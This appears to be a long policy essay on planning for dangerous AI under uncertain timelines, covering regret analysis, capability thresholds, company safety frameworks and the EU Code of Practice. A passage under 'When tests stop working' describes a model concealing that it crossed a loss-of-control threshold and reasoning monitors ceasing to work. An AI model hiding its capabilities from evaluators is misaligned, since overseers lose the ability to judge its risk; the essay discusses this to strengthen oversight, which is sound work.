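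RAND did not have to predict what a future Congress would do. But for the likelihood of an attack, it started from the estimates of a company that advises insurers, then tested higher and lower values. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) warns that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. The insurance case supports a milder conclusion, that analysts can use a prediction safely if they check how wrong it could be without changing the decision.

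### Three plans and their regrets

The government can do a small version of this by hand. Suppose it has three plans for the response team. The crash plan is to hire everyone within a year, at whatever salary they ask. The slow plan is to train specialists in-house over six years. The staged plan is to set up a small team now, and to sign contracts and vet reservists so that the team can grow within months.

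The table gives invented losses in units of £100 million. Each loss includes the cost of the plan and the damage it fails to prevent. "Early" means that the dangerous AI arrives by the end of 2029.

| Plan | Loss if early | Loss if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Slow | 20 | 2 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Staged | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

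A plan's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss any of the plans would have had in the same future. If AI arrives early, the crash plan does best with a loss of 4. The staged plan's loss is 6, so its regret is 2. If AI arrives late, the slow plan does best with a loss of 2. The staged plan's loss is 3, so its regret is 1. The staged plan is not the best in either future, but its largest regret, 2, is smaller than the largest regret of either other plan.

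A minister who cared only about the worst possible loss would choose the crash plan, which never loses more than 5. Neither rule needs a probability, but they give different answers, so choosing between them still requires a judgement about which mistakes matter.

Let p be the chance of early arrival. The expected losses are:

- crash plan: 4p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − p
- slow plan: 20p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 18p
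- staged plan: 6p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 3p

The staged plan beats the slow plan when 3 + 3p < 2 + 18p, or when p is above 1/15 (about 7%). It beats the crash plan when 3 + 3p < 5 − p, or when p is below 50%. It therefore has the lowest expected loss anywhere in the experts' range of 15–45%, and replacing that range with a figure of exactly 31% would not change the decision.

Ord's March forecast put the chance between 10% and 20%, and Kokotajlo's put it between 27% and 50%, if their milestones can stand in for an AI that attacks hospitals. Both forecasters should therefore support the staged plan. The November forecasts are harder to fit in, because they put the chance of full white-collar automation before 2028 at 35–65%. At 65% the crash plan would be better, with an expected loss of 4.35 against 4.95 for the staged plan. Ruling out the slow plan still matters far more than choosing correctly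 between the other two, because at 65% the government would lose only £60 million more on average with the staged plan than with the crash plan, but over £900 million more with the slow plan.

The result is more sensitive to whether the small team can grow within months, which the government can investigate itself. The staged plan's loss of 6 assumes that it can. Suppose the reservists have other jobs that they can't leave, and the loss if AI is early is 9 instead. The staged plan then has the lowest expected loss only when p is between about 8% and 29%, and its largest regret rises to 5, so the crash plan does best on regret. Ministers might therefore learn more from calling up the reservists for a weekend exercise than from another forecast.

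Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which plan is best under the regret rule. Suppose an official adds a fourth plan, a wartime mobilisation that would lose only 1 if AI is early but 12 if it is late. Its largest regret is 10, so nobody would choose it on this rule. But it lowers the best possible loss in the early future from 4 to 1, which raises the staged plan's largest regret to 5 and leaves the crash plan's at 3. The crash plan is now best under the rule, so an official who wanted it could get it by proposing something more extreme. Adding the mobilisation doesn't change the other plans' expected losses, and the staged plan would still have the lowest if the probability of early arrival is between 7% and 50%. Planners should therefore calculate both regret and expected loss, and be suspicious if including an option that nobody wants changes the preferred plan.

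### What should a government be able to do?

The table covers one team and one kind of attack, but Mengesha and colleagues try to choose preparations for many kinds of AI crisis. To justify this broader approach, they cite the failure of Britain's influenza plans in the Covid-19 pandemic and an official review that recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

Their four kinds of crisis are cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For cyberattacks, they combine three yes-or-no features to get eight scenarios. The features are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. In one scenario, nobody intends harm, many people have access, and the AI acts without approval. For example, an ordinary company's AI agent might shut down a hospital's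 systems while trying to fix them.

They then list 65 abilities that a government might need. Each combines an action with something to act on, such as containing an AI system already in use. For every ability and scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no gating questions. Does the scenario create a need for this ability? Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? The raters then score the ability's effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales.

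A government can apply different rules to the same ratings, depending on what it cares about.

| Rule | When an ability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It has a major effect on the outcome, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It helps and costs only the state's own money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps and nothing can replace it |
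| Worst-case | It helps, nothing can replace it, and the scenario threatens human existence |

Most of the rules rank the abilities in nearly the same order. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries come near the top under almost every rule. If this finding holds up, a government could begin with those two before its ministers agree on how much risk to accept.

The decisive-only rule is the exception. Mobilising institutions is decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use is decisive in 32%, the highest share for any ability. Coordination helps in many crises but is seldom enough to end one. A government that followed the other rules could become very good at coordination and still have no way to shut down a dangerous system.

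The agreement among the other four rules is also less impressive than it looks, because some of it comes from how Mengesha and colleagues wrote the rules. All four count an ability if its effectiveness is at least in the middle of the scale, and they differ only in what else they require. The one rule that requires higher effectiveness, decisive-only, gives a different order.

The evidence is limited in any case. The team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of the 65 abilities, each rated at most twice. Eight combinations for each of four dangers would make 32 scenarios, but the paper's discussion of its limitations refers to 28. If there are 28, the 4% figure represents a single scenario, so one rater changing their mind could double it. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the ranking tentative and offer it mainly to show how the method works.

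Two of their tentative findings are relevant to the response team. In most scenarios, the government could not use 12 of the 13 abilities in time without preparing them first, although existing institutions could improvise more in cyber and biological crises than in the other two. And in some scenarios where people lose control of AI, lacking any one of 12 abilities would make the response fail. This is a problem for staged plans, which assume that a partial defence does some good. If a response needs both a way to find the dangerous system and the legal power to switch it off, having only one may be useless.

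Their cheapest recommendations are to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and to check that officials have working contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. They cite research from the think tank Chatham House, which found that governments built such networks during earlier crises rather than before them. One was the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, which disrupted British hospitals.

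The method ranks abilities without considering what they cost, so planners can't use it alone to divide a budget. If joint action with allies helps in twice as many scenarios as a hospital backup system but costs ten times as much, a government with little money may be better off buying the backup system.

### Which measures depend on the date?

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Some are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a technology quite unlike today's. These include technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. By contrast, strict safety rules that take effect immediately make sense only if AI arrives early, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense only if it arrives late.

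Planners often know which dates they are assuming but don't write them down. If a ministry recorded that its jobs policy assumes no major disruption before 2035, a later minister would know when to reopen the policy. Sarma and colleagues want planners to state these assumptions and decide what times or signs should prompt a review.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, applies a similar test to public institutions. He argues that their rules should stay usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or speeds up. He also wants institutions to classify each use of AI by how easily they could reverse an error. A mistaken prison sentence is harder to put right than a mistaken hospital appointment, so the use of AI in sentencing deserves stronger safeguards under any forecast. Neither work tests its advice on real decisions. Language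 models drafted most of the RAND report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

Planners also need to consider lead times when sorting measures. Testing laboratories and international forums can take years to build, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their preparations may not be ready in time if the earliest forecasts are right. Even a measure that would be useful in every scenario helps only if there is time to finish it. The table sorts some of the government's options and gives rough, illustrative lead times.

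| Measure | Time until it works | If AI arrives in 2027 | If AI arrives in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsing care with hospital networks off | Months | Useful | Useful, if rehearsals continue |
| Emergency contract with security firms | Weeks | Useful | Expired long before |
| Laboratory that tests AI for hacking ability | Two to three years | Too late | Useful |
| Ten-year training programme for engineers | Ten years for full effect | Too late | Useful |
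| Strict licensing of AI models from next year | One to two years | May be just in time | May have held back useful tools for over a decade |

Only the rehearsals are useful for both early and late arrival. The government can still prepare for both by combining measures, such as the emergency contract and the training programme. The budget as a whole can then be robust even if most of the items in it are useful for only one of the dates.

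Some measures that seem able to wait have a part that must start early. According to Sarma and colleagues, a government can decide how much to spend on retraining after it sees people losing their jobs. But unemployment insurance laws, benefits that workers keep when they change employers, and places on training courses take years to arrange. If ministers start only after mass layoffs, the help will reach workers after they have needed it most. The government should therefore build the system early and decide later how much to spend through it.

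Research and training lose value if the government keeps stopping and starting them. A university that hires cybersecurity lecturers because of one forecast and dismisses them because of the next may have neither lecturers nor graduates when they are needed. Sarma and colleagues recommend steady funding for such programmes regardless of the latest timelines. Within two years, the AI Futures Project pushed its forecast dates back by four years and then brought them forward by several, so a programme that followed them would have changed its plans at least twice before its first students graduated.

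### Should most effort go to early arrival?

People who agree on preparing for both early and late arrival can still disagree about how much effort each deserves. In Forethought's essay, Ord argues that governments, universities and charities do too little to prepare for AI arriving soon. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may have focused too much on early arrival. They hear many appeals for work that will produce results within two or three years, and may neglect projects that need five or more, such as founding a research field, training students or starting an organisation.

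Ord offers his own career as evidence. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members. When Ord met the researcher Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field Ord had never heard of, called AI governance. It now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord chose these examples because they succeeded. Many organisations founded in 2009 have closed, and a planner would need to know about those too before deciding how much to expect from a new one.

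Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time once they allow for the chance that AI arrives first. He doesn't want everyone to switch to slow projects, and he says he doesn't know how people who work on AI risk divide their time.

A commenter agreed with much of the essay but thought that most people should focus on early arrival. The commenter argued that early AI would be more dangerous, so the same work would prevent more harm, and that a world that still resembles today's is easier to plan for. The commenter also gave a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Finally, the commenter argued that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI arrives late, but that the reverse is less true.

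Kokotajlo's March forecast by presidential term shows how the first of these arguments changes the balance. Suppose that, compared with arrival in the third term or later, a year's work has three times as much influence on the outcome if AI arrives in the present term and twice as much if it arrives in the next term.

| Presidential term | Chance of arrival | Influence | Chance × influence | Share of total |
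|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 28% | 3 | 84 | 44% |
| Next | 35% | 2 | 70 | 37% |
| Third | 13% | 1 | 13 | 7% |
| Later | 24% | 1 | 24 | 13% |

The present term's share rises from 28% to 44%, but later terms still account for more than half of the total. The present term's influence weight would have to be above 3.8 for its share to exceed half, and about 34 for its share to reach 90%. A moderate belief that early work matters more therefore justifies a tilt towards the present term, but only an extreme belief justifies ignoring later terms.

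The probabilities matter as much as the weights. Lifland and colleagues have moved their forecasts earlier since March. If the present term's chance were 50% and the others shrank in proportion, the same weights would give the present term 67%. The commenter's position would then follow without any extreme assumption.

These shares of importance are also the right shares of effort only if each doubling of the effort devoted to a term adds the same amount of benefit. In that case, if x is the effort for a term and s is its share of importance, the total benefit is the sum of s × log(x) over all the terms. An extra hour on a term then adds benefit in proportion to s/x. The best division of effort makes s/x equal for every term, so each term's share of effort should match its share of importance, and the present term should get 44%. If returns fell more slowly, it would make sense to concentrate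 more heavily on the most important term.

The commenter's last argument, about work that carries over, can change the answer even more. Suppose a fraction t of the work for the present term is also useful in later ones, but none of the later work helps now. With x as the share of effort for the present term, the benefit becomes

0.44 × log(x) + 0.56 × log(1 − x + tx),

which is highest at x = 0.44/(1 − t). If nothing carries over, the present term gets 44% of the effort. If a quarter does, it gets 59%, and if half does, it gets 88%. Two people who agree on every date and weight could thus recommend almost opposite careers because one expects more of today's work to last.

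Some preparations for early arrival will stay useful longer than others. Rehearsals for treating patients without a network should be nearly as useful in 2040 as in 2027, if staff keep doing them. An agreement with two leading AI companies to cut off attackers' access may be useless by then. Ord points out that by 2035 the leading companies could be different, an investment bubble may have burst, and China may be ahead in chips because export controls pushed it to build its own industry. He concludes that planners who take late arrival seriously should tie less of their work to the details of today's world.

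Some work that prepares for early arrival could do harm if AI arrives late. Another reader objected that AI companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify building the technology first, supposedly to make it safe, and that this brings its arrival closer. If a fifth of the effort did this kind of damage, t would be −0.2 and the present term's best share would fall to 37%. The same concern applies to a researcher who uses up a government's trust on an alarming campaign that makes sense only if AI arrives within two years.

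People can also undervalue slow projects by assuming they achieve nothing until they finish. A ten-year training programme may produce its first useful graduates after three years, and a doctoral student can advise a ministry before completing a thesis. A book that nobody can read before publication, however, is no help until then. Planners should ask when a project will begin to help as well as when it will be complete.

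### The costs of preparing too much

Both sides of this dispute assume that the effort is worthwhile if AI arrives when they expect. Much of the harm from over-preparing falls on people outside the dispute. Sarma and colleagues point out that money spent on speculative dangers can't go to present ones. One present danger to the government's hospitals would be criminals who lock up patient records and demand a ransom. If the crash plan hired away the engineers who defend hospitals against these criminals, the preparation would harm patients even if the AI attack never came.

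Premature rules also burden start-ups, and they could leave a few developers in control of AI by hindering openly available models. Sarma and colleagues think planners tend to underrate these harms because they appear late and are spread over many people, while everyone would notice a disaster that the government had failed to prepare for.

Leaving these costs out can change the choice of plan. In the regret table, the crash plan loses 5 if AI is late. If that figure omits £400 million of harm from weaker everyday security, the true loss is 9. The staged plan is then better than the crash plan until the chance of early arrival reaches 75%, rather than the 50% in the original table. A government that believed the November forecasts would have a reason to choose the crash plan under the original table but not under the corrected one.

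Preparing too much wastes the least when the preparation is useful before AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues cite *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for the point that a new AI ability may or may not help attackers more than defenders, depending on practical barriers to using it. For example, an AI may find a flaw in a hospital's software, but the attacker gains little if the hospital repairs flaws within a day, keeps its ventilators on a separate network and can restore its records from a backup.

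That is a strong argument for resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. The government can strengthen those barriers without knowing when AI will be able to attack hospitals. Most of them also work against human criminals, so the money is not wasted if that capability arrives late. In the readiness-date formula, the yearly loss from being early is therefore close to zero or even negative, which favours doing this work as soon as possible under any forecast.

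Resilience helps less against harm that can't be undone, such as deaths in a pandemic that somebody started with AI's help, than against harm that can, such as the loss of a hospital's files. Faster vaccines and better ventilation would limit the deaths, and would be worth having against natural diseases too. Sarma and colleagues argue that an AI able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even before any company sells it. A government therefore needs to test such systems before release and have the legal power to restrict them. These preparations take longer and have greater downsides if they prove premature, and planners will find it much harder to make them without settling when such AI is likely to arrive.

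## Can capability thresholds replace forecasts?

Planners who can't settle when dangerous AI will arrive can tie each protection to a capability instead of a date. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out this idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in 2024. An if-then commitment names a dangerous capability and the protection required once an AI system has it. In Karnofsky's main example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the required protection is ensuring that consumers can't easily get that help from it.

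People with very different timelines can agree to such a commitment. Someone who expects the capability in 2060 will expect signing to restrict companies very little for decades, while someone who expects it in 2027 is promised protection when it arrives. In the meantime, companies can keep developing harmless models.

A government with hospitals to protect could commit to acting at a capability threshold. If an AI system broke into a copy of a typical hospital's network without human help in at least half its attempts, the government would activate its emergency contract with private security firms within two weeks. Someone would have to run this test on every important new model, and an official would need the authority to activate the contract. If the testing and the authority are in place, and two weeks is soon enough, the government can manage without a forecast.

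### How AI companies use thresholds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its safety framework for European regulators, sorts models into three tiers by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A Tier 2 model can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or find and exploit useful weaknesses by itself. A Tier 3 model can, by itself, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI will not deploy a model without further protections if the remaining risk is above the level it accepts.

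Tiers 2 and 3 are worded almost the same as the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which the company still uses for its own decisions. Under the framework's 2025 version, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework relies on early-warning tests with lower alert thresholds, so that the company has time to act before a model reaches the critical level.

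Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the firmest promise, which was to pause development if a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now centres on roadmaps of planned safety work and published reports on risk.

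The new condition matters most when companies are close together. AI 2027 puts the leading company's real advantage at zero to two months. If two companies were level and both followed Anthropic's rule, neither would pause, however dangerous their models had become. The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Whether or not that is right, a government should not count on a company's pause to give its response team more time.

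### Why a threshold needs a forecast

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that companies can adapt, includes a threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it by solving, half the time, hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. The company needs some protections in place before it releases such a model, but it must have security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing the model "before developing a model that reaches this risk tier". A test result would come too late to meet that rule, because a model that passes the test already exists, so someone has to predict what the next model will be able to do.

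Let R be the time a measure takes to work and D the time in which the capability doubles. While the planner prepares, the capability grows by a factor of

2^(R/D).

If AI becomes dangerous at level C, the planner therefore has to start when AI reaches C divided by this factor. The table uses METR's doubling times for the time horizon since 2019 and since 2024. Between them is a doubling time of four months, which several groups have estimated more recently.

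| Time the measure takes | Growth at 207 days per doubling | Growth at four months | Growth at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Six months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| One year | 3.4 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| Three years | 39 times | 512 times | about 5,000 times |

Suppose officials decide that hospitals are in danger once AI has a time horizon of 40 hours, or a working week, on hacking tasks. If a protective measure takes six months to put in place, they should start work on it when the horizon reaches 22 hours if the horizon doubles every 207 days, 14 hours if it doubles every four months, and about 10 hours if it doubles every 89 days. They need to forecast the growth rate over the next six months, but not the date of AGI.

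Mistakes about the rate still matter. If officials assume a doubling time of 207 days and the true figure is 89, AI reaches the dangerous level 78 days after they start preparing the safety measure, which is then more than three months late. If they make the opposite mistake, the measure is ready eight months early. If a month late is nine times as bad as a month early, the first mistake does almost four times as much harm as the second, so officials should lean toward assuming the fast rate. Both errors are small compared with the differences between AGI forecasts, which are decades apart.

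This method does not work for a measure that takes three years to prepare. To have the response team ready in time, the government would have to start recruiting when the horizon was about an hour, five minutes or half a minute, depending on how fast the horizon grows. An AI system that can only manage five-minute tasks provides almost no evidence about whether AI will ever threaten hospitals. The ministry can use a threshold to decide when to activate an emergency contract, but it still needs a forecast reaching years ahead to decide whether to build the team.

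R must also include the time before anyone notices that the threshold has been crossed. If a company tests its models every three months and officials take a month to decide, a measure that needs two months can take six in all. METR suggests running quick tests each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) doubles. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training. If a company's effective compute grew twelvefold a year, the doubling rule would mean a test about every three months, and the sixfold rule alone would mean one about every nine.

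Frequent tests don't help much if progress comes in jumps. The record on the MATH benchmark rose by 43 points on the day one model came out, and testing earlier models more often would not have shown a gradual climb. A trigger therefore needs a safety margin wide enough for a large jump as well as for steady growth.

### OpenAI's two cyber levels

OpenAI's progress through its own capability levels shows how little warning a threshold can give. On 5 February 2026 it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, which the system card describes as a precaution. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

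The two designations were 208 days apart. If work had begun on the day of the first designation, a six-month measure would have been ready two days before OpenAI's August warning. A 15-month security upgrade would have been ready in May 2027, and the government's three-year response team in February 2029.

In February, nobody could have calculated this gap from the table, because OpenAI's levels describe kinds of attack rather than a quantity that can double. The gap is also only a rough measure of progress. GPT-5.3-Codex may have been somewhat below High when OpenAI gave it that rating, in which case models took less than seven months to get from High to Critical. If Astra's rating was also early, that would make the interval longer. In any case, one interval is very weak evidence about how long the next will be.

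But even a rough forecast would have been useful. The 2025 Preparedness Framework did not yet specify the safeguards for a Critical model, and required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had done so. A company that leaves this part of an if-then commitment unfinished will have to work out the safeguards in a hurry once a model reaches the threshold. If it saw a 10% chance of reaching the next level within six months, it would have good reason to write them immediately.

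Governments can sometimes get more warning by watching the leading company. Suppose attackers can't use the best private model because its developer restricts access, and models that anyone can download are nine months behind. When the private model reaches a threshold, hospitals get about nine months' notice before a downloadable model reaches it too. Officials still have to forecast how long the gap will last. The notice disappears if someone steals the private model, or if the model causes harm during testing.

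### The European duty to forecast

The European Union already expects AI companies to make forecasts of this sort. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act currently presumes that a model belongs in this group if it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. It doesn't explain in detail how to comply, so independent experts wrote a code that companies can follow.

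Measure 1.1 of the safety chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires a company to estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. The company must do this for every systemic risk it has divided into tiers. The estimate can be a time range or a probability distribution, and it "may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". The company must also justify the estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

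The wording allows ranges without requiring them, so a company could apparently comply with a single date and a good explanation. METR's template is stricter and has blanks, for each risk, for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, followed by the reasons. A regulator could apply the readiness rule directly to the 10th percentile, but if given only a single date, would have to guess the spread around it.

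The company must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. It must also review the framework at least once a year after putting a model on the market, and consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. That period would have covered OpenAI's entire move from High to Critical. But a company that reviewed its forecasts only once a year could have moved from one level to the next between reviews. The Code requires an earlier review if the company has reason to think its framework is no longer adequate, and a forecast that had clearly proved wrong would be one.

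Companies might fear that the AI Office will hold them to their predictions. Samwald and colleagues address this by stating that the Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change. This makes honest forecasts less risky for companies, but it also means that careless forecasts have few consequences.

The duty applies only to companies that sign the Code. The European Commission says the Code is voluntary and creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act. The list of signatories in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, but it can use other methods, which need not include a forecast.

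Another difficulty arises when a model reaches the highest tier. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), each company must define at least one tier that its models have not yet reached. OpenAI's public framework has three tiers for cyberattacks, and the description of the third is almost identical to that of the Critical level, which Astra reached in September. If Astra is at Tier 3, OpenAI needs to define a fourth tier before it has a cyberattack tier left to forecast. The public framework defines no tiers for harmful manipulation because OpenAI considers its approach to that risk exploratory.

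### Who gets to see the forecasts

OpenAI's public framework contains none of the timeline estimates that Measure 1.1 asks for. The company doesn't have to publish them, because signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only in limited circumstances (CSET, 2025). Anthropic's public prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is no substitute for such estimates, because it doesn't show when the company expects to pass a particular threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

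The AI Office may hold the most useful capability forecasts in the world, but a hospital administrator can't read them. A government outside the EU, such as Britain's, has no right under the Code to see them either. Secrecy has a purpose, since an estimate that a company will pass a threshold in four months may reveal when its next model is due.

One way around this is for companies to pool their forecasts. At a meeting in March 2026, the signatories discussed doing so anonymously. Each company could then share what it knows about its own next models without revealing its plans to competitors. Anonymity would also remove some of the temptation to distort forecasts, because a company can't use a forecast that nobody can trace to it to impress investors or reassure regulators.

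How the organisers combine the forecasts would matter a great deal. Suppose five companies each see a 10% chance of passing the Critical level within a year. The median is 10%, but hospitals are in danger as soon as any one company passes it. If the five outcomes were independent, the chance of that would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If the companies' progress depended entirely on the same discoveries, the chance that at least one of them passes the level would still be 10%. The actual chance is presumably in between, because companies copy each other's methods but train their models at different times. A pool that published only the median could therefore understate this chance by a factor of up to four. It would be better to ask each company for the chance that any company passes the level, and to publish the whole spread of answers.

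Anonymous forecasts are harder to score, since outsiders can't tell which company was right. The AI Office could score each company, because it also holds their individual estimates. Ten companies forecasting four risks each would produce 40 forecasts a year. But one advance could determine the outcomes of many of them at once, so the record would take years to become informative.

The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* covers its meeting on 17 July 2026, which dealt with monitoring models after release and with exceptions that companies make when a competitor takes risks. CADE mentions no decision on pooled forecasts. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for these models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests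 for information*, the Office sent companies its first formal requests three weeks later. To make the forecasting duty more useful, the Office could start by asking every signatory for the same three percentiles.

### Will anyone act when AI reaches a threshold?

Sarma and colleagues warn planners not to rely too heavily on such tripwires, because AI has passed earlier milestones without any change in policy. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which forecasters had thought very unlikely, but it is hard to name a law that changed as a result. By the time AI passes a milestone, people have often become used to slightly weaker systems or found reasons why the milestone never mattered.

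But most of those milestones had no measure, and thresholds with a stated consequence have a somewhat better record. METR's template lists three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose developers added protections because the models might have reached a threshold for biological weapons, without waiting for proof that they had. OpenAI also restricted some internal work when it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. But these companies were applying their own rules to their own products. A parliament that must vote money for hospitals is slower and has many other claims on its budget.

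A government can guard against inaction without fixing its whole response in advance by committing to a review. Within 30 days of the trigger, a minister would have to either announce a response or publish the reasons for doing nothing. The signs that Sarma and colleagues suggest for late-arrival planners are similar, since they are meant to prompt a reconsideration rather than a particular policy. The review adds a month to R, during which the capability grows by 10 to 30% at the rates in the table, but it lets the minister respond to the danger that has appeared, which may differ from the one officials imagined when they wrote the rule. Cheap, easily reversed measures, such as an extra rehearsal in every hospital, can begin automatically during the review.

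Experts may also dispute whether a model has reached the threshold. METR's version for cyberattacks gives a success rate and a task length, so two laboratories using the same tasks should get similar answers. However, a model might solve eight-hour competition problems and still fail to break into a real hospital's network. OpenAI describes its tiers in terms closer to the harm people fear, but somebody has to decide what counts as "reasonably hardened", and OpenAI acknowledges that its final decision is a holistic judgement of the evidence.

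Other thresholds also contain similar choices that are easy to miss. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice make biological or chemical weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021. If it compared the model with whatever novices can use today, each new model would look less dangerous as its competitors improved, even while novices became more capable. The 2021 baseline shows how far the world has moved from a time before these tools, while a current baseline would show how much one more release adds.

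In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms AI companies partly define for themselves. The companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would let outsiders compare companies without requiring them all to make the same choices. Officials could then see whether two companies disagree about a model or only about a definition, though not which company is right.

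### When tests stop working

A test can rule out a dangerous ability only if it is hard enough that some models fail it. Once every new model passes, the test can't distinguish a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one, and harder tests take months to build. METR's highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 25 times its lowest, a far larger gap than the growth that any six-month measure in the table has to allow for.

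Developers usually allow for error in capability tests by adding a safety margin. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has counted models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. The Code's margins must allow for abilities that appear after testing, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and users who get around the safeguards. This approach is sensible because a company with worse tests has to protect more models that may be harmless, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests.

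The margin fails if the test is harder than the real attack. Suppose a company tests its model on a mock hospital with better defences than most real ones. The model fails, so the company rules out the danger, but a criminal then uses the model to attack an ordinary hospital and succeeds. Officials should therefore ask whether the test is difficult and also whether an attacker could do serious harm with a model that fails it.

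A model may be able to hide that it has crossed a threshold for loss of control. OpenAI's Tier 2 includes models that can reliably avoid detection across several kinds of test, so a model in that tier with a motive to hide it could appear to be in Tier 1. Developers can look for indirect evidence, such as how the model reasons before it answers, but in OpenAI's Tier 3, monitoring that reasoning no longer works. A forecast based on the general trend would be a useful check because the model can't easily influence it. If the trend pointed to Tier 2 by spring and every test in summer still showed Tier 1, officials would have reason to doubt the tests as well as the trend.

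Outside evaluators can catch errors that a company misses or prefers not to find. Under the Code, signatories must give a sufficient number of them free access to their most advanced models after release, including versions with few safeguards. METR's template also provides for independent tests before release, except when a model is no riskier than an accepted one or the company can find nobody qualified. The second exception could become common if few people have the necessary skills. The AI Office has held a workshop on who should qualify (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*) and asked experts for advice on evaluators who work inside the companies (European Commission, *Call for participants*). Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Such a team could see a model months before its release,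 and those months count toward R.

### Commercial pressure

Companies apply the thresholds themselves and usually lose money by obeying them. CSET sees an advantage in the Code's requirement to define tiers beforehand, because a company then can't quietly raise its tolerance for risk when a profitable model is ready. But companies still choose how much risk to accept, and they can rewrite their frameworks before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause in the same month that OpenAI launched its first High model. Under the Code, a company must record how and why it changed its framework and send the new version to the AI Office. This lets the regulator see when a company weakens its framework but doesn't stop the company from doing so.

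Some frameworks include a "marginal-risk" clause from the start. It lets a company go further than its rules would otherwise allow if a competitor has already released a dangerous system, on the grounds that one more such system adds little harm. Each company's argument may be correct on its own. But if the first company misjudges its model and four others then cite it, the usual limits no longer restrain any of them. At the July meeting, the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the Office also set strict requirements on evidence and procedure in its account of the meeting, published on 3 August.

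A forecast can reduce this pressure if it arrives early enough. A company that learns in September that its finished model needs another six months of security work will lose six months of sales. If it had seen a substantial chance of this in February, it could have done the work while training the model and kept both its rule and its release date.
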